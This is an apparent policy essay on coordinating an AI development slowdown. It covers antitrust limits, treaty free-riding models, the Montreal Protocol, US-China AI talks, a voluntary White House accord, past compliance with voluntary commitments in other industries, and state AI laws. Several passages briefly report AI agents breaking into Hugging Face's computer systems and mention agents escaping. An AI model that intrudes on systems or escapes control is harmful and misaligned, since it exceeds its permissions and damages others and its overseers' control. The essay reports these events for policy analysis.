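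In September, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between the laboratories, or at least enable them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration thinks the companies want protection from competitors. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Three of the four remedies depend on officials he appoints or on his signature, and he could veto a new exemption.

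*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a complaint filed in California on 18 September by four subscribers to the companies' AI services. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that a joint slowdown reduces the value of what they pay for. They accept that each company may slow down by itself. They cite the chief executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September and the employees' statement in July as evidence of an agreement.

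This evidence looks thin. The executives endorsed a direction without agreeing on any terms, and the statement was addressed to the government. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination between rivals as an illegal agreement. But a weak case can still be expensive to defend, and this one came six days after the essay, before the companies had agreed to delay anything. A company's lawyer would have good reason to advise it against joining any meeting about limits on training.

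### Free riders

Even a lawful agreement binds only those who join it. Countries that stay out of a treaty can benefit from other countries' restraint without restraining themselves, which economists call free riding. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Since no world government can make countries join, he asked which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

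Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each country that shows restraint loses 2.5 but brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten show restraint, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. If one leaves and the other nine continue, the one that left gains 9 and loses nothing, so it does better outside.

Countries keep leaving until only three remain. Each of these gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one more left, the other two would be losing 0.5 each and would give up as well, so the leaver would end up with nothing. The treaty therefore holds at three members, while the seven outsiders gain 3 each. In general, if restraint costs c and brings each country b, the stable number of members is

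c/b, rounded up to a whole number.

A higher cost makes the treaty larger but less valuable. At a cost of 9.5, all ten countries are needed and all ten stay, but each gains only 0.5. Barrett concluded more generally that self-enforcing treaties either have few members or achieve little more than the countries would have achieved without them.

An agreement on AI may be easier to reach than in this example in one respect. Only a few companies in two countries can train the most capable models, so a small agreement could cover most of the danger. But outsiders are a greater threat in AI than in Barrett's example, where they only enjoy a benefit they did not help provide. An AI outsider could overtake the members or cause the disaster they were trying to prevent, and the fear of either makes restraint harder for every member.

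A longer pause therefore needs more participants. A delay of a few weeks needs only the leading American developers. AI Futures Project estimates that a halt of more than about a year would also need China, and one of more than a couple of years would need developers elsewhere too.

Outsiders in AI also depend on the leaders more than polluters depend on each other. Because Chinese companies copy so much American work, AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well. On this view, the United States could begin alone, then respond in kind if China adopted similar rules or loosen its limits if China sped up.

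### How the Montreal Protocol got everyone to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful answer to free riding. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. These gases were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed at the start, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it.

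Richer countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level in 1989, cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and halve it from 1998. As the science grew more alarming and substitutes improved, the parties tightened the schedule, and in 1992 they moved the complete phase-out in richer countries to 1996. A qualified majority could speed up agreed cuts for all parties, including those that had voted against the change, so no single country had the veto that each power held in the nuclear test talks.

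Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Barrett regards these trade limits as central to the protocol's success. The example of ten countries, in which restraint costs 2.5, can be extended by assuming that trade between any two of them is worth 0.6 to each and that members refuse to trade with outsiders.

If six others have already joined, a country that joins gets 7 from the members' restraint, including its own, gives up 2.5 and keeps trade worth 3.6 with the other members, for a total of 8.1. If it stays out, it gets 6 from the members' restraint and 1.8 from trade with the three remaining outsiders, for a total of 7.8. If only five have joined, staying out yields 7.4 and joining only 6.5. The treaty therefore needs a critical mass of six members, after which each remaining country does better by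 joining. The protocol's drafters had a similar idea when they required ratification by at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, before it could take effect.

The trade limits alone might have looked like bullying to poorer countries, which had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties added a fund to help pay for these countries' switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

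The bargain was also unusually cheap for the countries that led it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and save it about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes. In Barrett's terms, the United States' cost of acting (c) was smaller than its own benefit from acting (b), so it had no reason to free ride.

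Cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about six years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Ozone protection could tolerate a delay of that length, but the parties to an AI agreement might have less than a year to respond to cheating.

### What an AI agreement has to work with

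Several proposed AI agreements include staged limits, and some would start with a critical mass of members because the United States and China would join together. The other features of the Montreal Protocol are harder to copy.

AI has no good equivalent of the substitute chemicals. Customers could keep using existing models during a pause, which makes it less painful than a ban on refrigeration would have been. But existing models wouldn't give a company or government the lead it hoped to gain from new ones. A safer kind of model that worked nearly as well would change this, because its makers would profit from a ban on the dangerous kind, as DuPont did. There is also no fund to help poorer countries, though the draft treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure.

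Trade limits would be hard to apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because customs officers can't stop a file at the border as they can physical goods. If one outsider published a model above the agreed limit, the members' own customers could use it at once, and nobody could recall the copies. The members could forbid cloud companies to host it, but that would hinder large businesses more than determined individuals. They would do better to act before the model was trained, while its developer still needed thousands of chips.

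The United States already restricts these chips. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also acted against Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

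These controls could hurt China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027 and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports this forecast and describes how China could retaliate by restricting its exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its export curbs on these minerals, but a researcher at its Commerce Ministry said it still had "many options".

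However, the chip controls give China no reason to join a pause, because Washington has not offered to lift them in return for Chinese restraint. The most important feature of the Montreal trade limits was that a country could escape them by joining. Amodei would keep the chip controls even after an agreement. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, but that depends on the state of American technology and not on anything China does.

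A reasonable argument for keeping the controls anyway is that chips delivered as a reward would stay in China if the deal collapsed, and the shift in power could itself cause the collapse. Washington could reduce that danger by instead offering access to monitored data centres outside China, since it could cut off that access after a breach. Washington may not have long to use this leverage. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few H200s as China tries to build its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is probably many years behind.

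### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Chinese state media have been suspicious of the American plans for pacing. China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware. The complaint has some merit, since Amodei wants democratic countries to set their own limits first while keeping their lead.

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the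 American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

As in the third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one side would use the channel to warn the other about a dangerous event, but neither would have to pause anything. The governments also need to decide which events deserve a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The second threshold is easier to agree on, but it would have excluded the Hugging Face attack, which did little economic damage. Many insiders regard that attack as the clearest warning so far.

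Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the next dialogue would cover both the alert channel and the sharing of testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Common tests would help with a later agreement, because the parties could not enforce a capability threshold that each measured differently.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It covers how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip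 row* found no major breakthrough. Trump also said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The US and Chinese governments set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, and the two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be near the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it is unlikely to accept limits that preserve an American lead. He still thinks the talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

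Triolo points out that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, since officials cannot pass on warnings they never receive. The governments would also have to keep sensitive details in those reports from each other. A report detailed enough to explain how an agent escaped could reveal a security flaw or a training method, and a company that expects its government to share such details with a rival state will be tempted to report as little as possible.

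## Voluntary accords and their record of compliance

Governments depend on AI companies to report their own failures, and the United States has so far left most other safety decisions to the companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to monitor their models and let outsiders check the monitoring. Researchers have measured how well AI companies kept similar promises made in 2023 and 2024, and how well chemical firms, carmakers and nuclear power plant operators kept older promises of their own.

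### What the six companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. President Trump also signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 promises, are not among the signatories.

The accord is one page long, plus signatures. It consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The Standard reports that the companies and the administration set dates for these layers on 3 December.

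| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
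| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

These terms leave many decisions to the companies. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord does not define an independent auditor, say what auditors must test or require anyone to publish the results. The accord also does not tell a board committee what to do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, so even Faculty, whose parent company has a joint business with Anthropic, might qualify. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that companies can "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump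 and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

Auditors also need records to examine. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure says in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that these need to cover a model's training data, how the model changed and what it did once in use. Everpure sells storage for such records, but he is right that an auditor without them would have to rely on the AI company's account.

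A company could satisfy all four layers while training new models as fast as it liked. Business Standard interprets this as deliberate, since Trump rejects calls for a slowdown and wants to keep America's lead over China.

### A promise without legal force

The accord sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The signatories wrote that they were committed to the measures whether or not these became law.

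A voluntary promise can have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. After an accident, for example, a victim's lawyer could ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its rivals had all promised to hire one. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive their customers, so it is risky to announce a safeguard that does not exist.

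The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). Trump announced the group on 4 October, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline. The administration could use the report to say whether the companies kept their commitments under the accord, though nobody has promised that it will.

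### What the December dates can show

The Super Intelligence Force also held the December meeting, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The resulting dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor or published its plan. Folha de Pernambuco reports that the plan due on 31 December must include a timetable for the technical controls.

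The companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start with nothing to audit against. The signatories also stressed the need to develop standards for the audits, but those standards have no date. The board committees are only supposed to "aim" to meet in time.

The clearest sign so far that companies are following through is that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside assessors before the December meeting. The requirement for an internal team may change little, since many developers already have safety teams, as Crowell & Moring point out. By February it should be clear whether the companies have set up the four layers, but learning whether the layers detect problems will take longer.

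### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about dangers, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Several applied only to models more powerful than the best models at the time.

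In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on whether public evidence showed they had met them. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

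A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and some signatories had no frontier model to protect. The scores are better evidence that the public could not check the promises than that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues draw a similar lesson and want companies to disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they meet each commitment.

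### The promises made in Seoul

The next round came in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, so the commitments extended beyond the American companies that signed the 2026 accord. Fortune (2024) reported that a group of participants in the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, had already argued in an open letter for enforceable rules instead of voluntary measures.

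Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework, some after the deadline. Musk's xAI published a draft on time and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the revision in August. xAI lost only some goodwill by being late, so there is little reason to expect punctuality under the 2026 accord.

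*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent, and one that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. A low score is not a breach, because the criteria are far stricter than anything the companies had promised. But nearly all the frameworks failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause, so nobody can tell when those companies have broken their promise to stop.

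Companies have also kept their promise to publish a document by a set date much better than their promise to stop, which could mean giving up a product. Anthropic signed the Seoul text, but in February 2026 it dropped its own pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, a decision that is hard to reconcile with its signature.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry began a similar experiment in 1988. Four years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public distrusted the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Every member had to take part, but members assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside audits for more than a decade. It could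 in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but it did not do so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They followed about 3,600 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law already required. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Members had higher emissions than comparable non-members and reduced their emissions more slowly after the programme began.

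King and Lenox explain this as free riding. The public could not easily tell one chemical company from another, so a member benefited from the programme's reputation whether or not it did what the programme required. The programme may also have attracted companies with poor records that wanted to use membership as cover.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later tried to allow for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69 per cent.

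The difference makes sense if companies keep the promises that serve their own interests. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. By the same reasoning, AI companies should be fairly reliable about protecting their weights from theft and keeping their agents out of other firms' computers. Wang and colleagues found the least evidence of compliance on weight security, but secrecy probably explains more of that low score than neglect, since companies have strong reasons of their own to protect their weights. Companies should be less reliable about promises to slow down for everyone's safety, because the benefits, like those of cutting pollution, go mostly to other people.

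### The carmakers' 140 grams

Unlike the chemical programme, the European carmakers' accord had an overall numerical target. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of CO₂ per kilometre by 2008, about 25 per cent below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same figure by 2009. In return, the Commission held off legislating but said it would consider doing so if the industry fell short.

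Average emissions from new cars fell from 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 1995 to 153.6 in 2008, a cut of about 32 of the promised 46 grams, or 70 per cent. Carmakers blamed customers who wanted bigger cars, and safety rules that made cars heavier. There was some truth in that, but the target also covered the industry as a whole and set no share for each company, so a company that sold heavy, profitable cars could leave the cuts to makers of small ones. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, three-quarters of the 20 main brands were improving too slowly in 2005.

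In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate, and the EU adopted a regulation in April 2009. The regulation required an average of 130 grams by 2015, with limits phased in from 2012. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and faced fines of up to €95 for each gram over the target on each car sold. At the full rate, a company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 10 grams would owe €950 million.

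Official average emissions then fell much faster, by 4.9 grams a year between 2007 and 2015, compared with 1.9 grams a year between 2000 and 2007. The industry got below 130 grams two years early. High fuel prices, the recession and new national taxes on dirty cars also contributed, so the law accounts for only part of the difference.

The official figures also exaggerate the gain because they come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that helped to expose Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, compared the tests with fuel use on the road. It found that cars emitted 9 per cent more than their official figure in 2001 and 42 per cent more in 2015. The official average fell from 169.7 to 119.5 grams over those years, a cut of 30 per cent. Adjusted for the gap, it fell from

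169.7 × 1.09 ≈ 185 to 119.5 × 1.42 ≈ 170 grams,

which is only about 8 per cent. Carmakers had learned to prepare cars for the test. Fines gave them a stronger reason to cut emissions and also a stronger reason to manipulate the measurement, as a perplexity limit would for AI companies.

### How much a threat of law is worth

The carmakers made their promise partly to avoid a law. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli analysed such bargains in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Suppose a law would cost a company L and has probability p of passing. If a voluntary promise would prevent the law, the company gains from any promise that costs less than

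p × L.

If a law would cost a company 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the company will accept a voluntary cost of up to 10 to avoid it. If the chance rises to one in two, it will accept up to 50. Companies therefore promise little when legislation is unlikely, which fits the 2026 accord. Trump had told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so the six signatories had little to fear from his administration. They still faced some threat from the states, several of which were already passing their own laws, including one in Illinois that requires safety audits.

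Even a strong threat may fail if it applies to the industry as a whole. Suppose again that a law would cost each of six companies 100. Keeping the promise costs a company 10 and lowers the chance of the law by 5 percentage points. If all six comply, the chance falls by 30 points, which is worth 30 to each company, so each has a net gain of 20. But whatever the others do, a company that breaks the promise saves 10 and adds only 5 to its own expected cost from the law, so each of the six does better by cheating.

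A fairly small penalty can fix this if it falls only on the company that cheats. In the example, any penalty above 5 is enough. It could be a fine, a lost government contract or a public report of the failure that drives away customers. The European regulation had such a penalty, unlike the carmakers' promise. Responsible Care had one on paper, but members had no reason to expect the association to use it.

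The threat also loses force if lawmakers relax as soon as companies sign, because the companies then get what they wanted before they have done anything. The carmakers went eleven years without a regulation in exchange for a promise they did not keep. The accord's December dates at least let Congress see what the companies have done by the end of January before it decides how far to rely on their promise.

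### Programmes that did better

American nuclear power companies regulated themselves much more successfully. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams of experienced engineers regularly inspect and grade every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute read out the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where those with poor grades had to face their peers. The industry's insurer also used the grades in setting premiums.

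The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO was only partly responsible for the decline, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also become stricter. INPO had complained privately for years about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In March 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's persuasion worked much better once the Commission had shown that it could shut down a reactor.

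Nuclear companies also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They believed that another serious accident anywhere in the country could close all their plants, and most had regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping each other. AI companies may come to share this fear, especially after the Hugging Face attack, but they compete for the same customers and would lose business by delaying.

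The evidence is weaker for the 33/50 programme, which the Environmental Protection Agency began in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. About 1,300 took part, and American industry reached the second goal a year early. Participants could not hide poor results, because the law made every large plant publish its releases each year. But the measured decline included cuts made before the programme began, and the Montreal Protocol was already forcing companies to give up two of the chemicals. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) found that the programme reduced releases significantly in its first years, but Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) attributed much of the decline to an existing trend.

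Trump has said that the accord's signatories will help police one another, according to MeriTalk. INPO shows that the chief executives of competing companies can do this if they have independent inspectors, comparable grades and an insurer that charges more for bad grades. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which develops common standards and helps its members share information but does not inspect them. The signatories' outside auditors could supply grades, but only if they all used the same tests and could tell the other companies which one had failed.

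## Turning a bargain into binding law

A law can require every developer's auditors to use the same tests, and it binds companies that never signed an accord. But legislators rarely enact a deal exactly as the parties struck it. They answer to voters, so companies and reformers have to bargain again, with more people involved.

### What each side trades

Companies mainly want certainty. A developer that commits billions to data centres wants to know which rules will apply when they open, and a statute is harder to change than a voluntary accord or a presidential order. Reformers want duties that a court can enforce.

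To win companies over, lawmakers can protect them from lawsuits, for example by capping damages or by treating compliance with the rules as a defense. They can also delay when the law takes effect. Exempting small firms removes some of a bill's most sympathetic opponents, but it means the law won't cover a dangerous model if a small firm builds one.

In the United States, lawmakers can also offer preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than the federal rule, while a federal floor lets them. Suppose a company operates in every state, the federal rule has strictness f, and the strictest state rule has strictness s. Under a ceiling the company must meet f. Under a floor it must meet

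max(f, s).

A federal floor gives companies a single national rule only if it is at least as strict as every state's rule. Much of the federal argument over AI in 2026 has been about this choice.

### Does negotiating a rule prevent lawsuits?

In negotiated rulemaking, an American agency invites the companies, campaigners and others affected by a planned rule to draft it together. Supporters expected this to save time and leave nobody with a reason to sue. Congress endorsed the method in 1990.

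Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested whether negotiating rules saves time and reduces litigation. Negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for EPA rules in general. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules (50 per cent) in court, compared with roughly 26 per cent of the agency's significant rules.

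Twelve negotiated rules are a small sample. If they had the same 26 per cent chance of a lawsuit as other rules, six or more of them would end up in court about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is only modest evidence that negotiation provokes lawsuits. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that negotiation prevents most lawsuits, because if negotiation had halved the chance to 13 per cent, six or more of the 12 would end up in court only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

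Philip Harter, a lawyer who helped to design the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had measured the wrong things. Some of the delays came after the negotiators had finished, and some of the lawsuits were minor, soon withdrawn or about points outside the agreement. After excluding these, Harter found that negotiation saved a good deal of time and largely prevented serious challenges. Coglianese answered in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that many lawsuits against ordinary rules are also withdrawn or settled, so a fair comparison has to count lawsuits against both kinds of rules in the same way. He is right, but a simple count gives a formality the same weight as a serious challenge.

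Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) interviewed people involved in eight negotiated EPA rules and six comparable ordinary ones. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the rule, and said they had learned more. Negotiation may therefore be worthwhile even if it prevents few lawsuits.

An agency can also depart from what the negotiators agreed. In 1991 oil companies, environmental groups and state officials reached an agreement with the EPA on cleaner petrol. Under pressure from corn growers, the agency later added a requirement that favoured ethanol. The oil industry sued, and a court struck the requirement down in 1995. A year later, in a case about student loans, another federal court rejected the idea that an official's promise to adopt a consensus could bind the agency. AI developers who negotiated a speed limit with officials would likewise be unsure of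 its terms until the agency issued the final rule.

### Two tobacco deals

In the 1990s, most American states sued cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The two sides made a national deal in June 1997 that needed Congress to pass a law, and a smaller one in November 1998 that did not.

| | June 1997 settlement | November 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to approve it | Congress | The companies and 46 states |
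| Payments | $368.5 billion over 25 years | About $206 billion over 25 years, with payments continuing afterwards |
| Marketing | No outdoor advertising, and no people or cartoons in advertisements | No billboards, cartoons or branded clothing |
| Federal control of nicotine | Yes, but no ban for at least 12 years | None |
| Targets for youth smoking | Penalties if it did not fall by 60 per cent in ten years | None |
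| What the companies gained | No class actions, no punitive damages for past conduct and a yearly cap on other damages | An end to the states' own claims |

The tobacco companies offered more in 1997 because they wanted protection from smokers' lawsuits. The states could not provide it, since the right to sue belonged to millions of people who had taken no part in the talks. Congress could, but many public health leaders objected to giving the industry any such protection.

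Senator John McCain's committee raised the payments to $516 billion in April 1998 and weakened the companies' protection. The companies withdrew their support within days and spent about $40 million on advertising against the bill. In May the Senate voted to remove the remaining cap on damages. Senators also attached tax cuts and a programme against illegal drugs. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three fewer than needed, and the bill died.

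Five months later, the companies settled with the 46 states whose claims were still open. The other four states had already made separate deals worth about $40 billion. This time each side traded only what it controlled. The companies raised the price of a pack by 45 cents on the day of the agreement, so smokers paid much of the cost.

The agreement did not say how states should spend the money. In recent years they have used less than 3 per cent of their tobacco revenue, including taxes, to prevent smoking. The payments they receive also fall when cigarette sales fall, so states have a financial interest in the industry doing well. Small manufacturers outside the agreement undercut the companies that had joined, and the small manufacturers' market share grew from under 1 per cent to about 8 per cent within several years. The big companies shifted their marketing from billboards to discounts,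 and their total marketing spending rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003.

Even so, the share of American 17- and 18-year-olds who smoked fell from 36.5 per cent in 1997 to 21.6 per cent in 2006. The price increase and higher state taxes probably helped. Opponents of the first deal were also right that the industry would pay without immunity. But federal control of tobacco products, which the companies had been ready to accept in 1997, did not become law until 2009.

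### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to get an outside audit every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage, and let the state sue them if a catastrophe occurred.

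In August 2024 Wiener made concessions, many of them to Anthropic. He dropped a new state agency, criminal penalties for lying about safety plans, and most of the attorney general's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them for something dangerous.

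Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for catastrophes, and Wiener gave up outside audits before it passed.

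Compliance can amount to very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies by publishing a bare framework in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Still, Wiener's retreat produced a law that other states could copy.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature agreed to amend it.

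The amendments replaced most of the text with California's wording. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The bill's sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California allows 15 days for most incidents. They also gained an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. The department can write some detailed rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the federal government could.

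By copying California's law, New York gave companies much of the uniformity they wanted from a federal law. Illinois then went further by requiring outside audits, which the other two states' laws do not, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### Europe postpones its own rules

The European Union had already passed its AI Act in 2024, so companies bargained over when it would apply. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

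An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed most high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery, it delayed them by a year, to August 2028. It also extended some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

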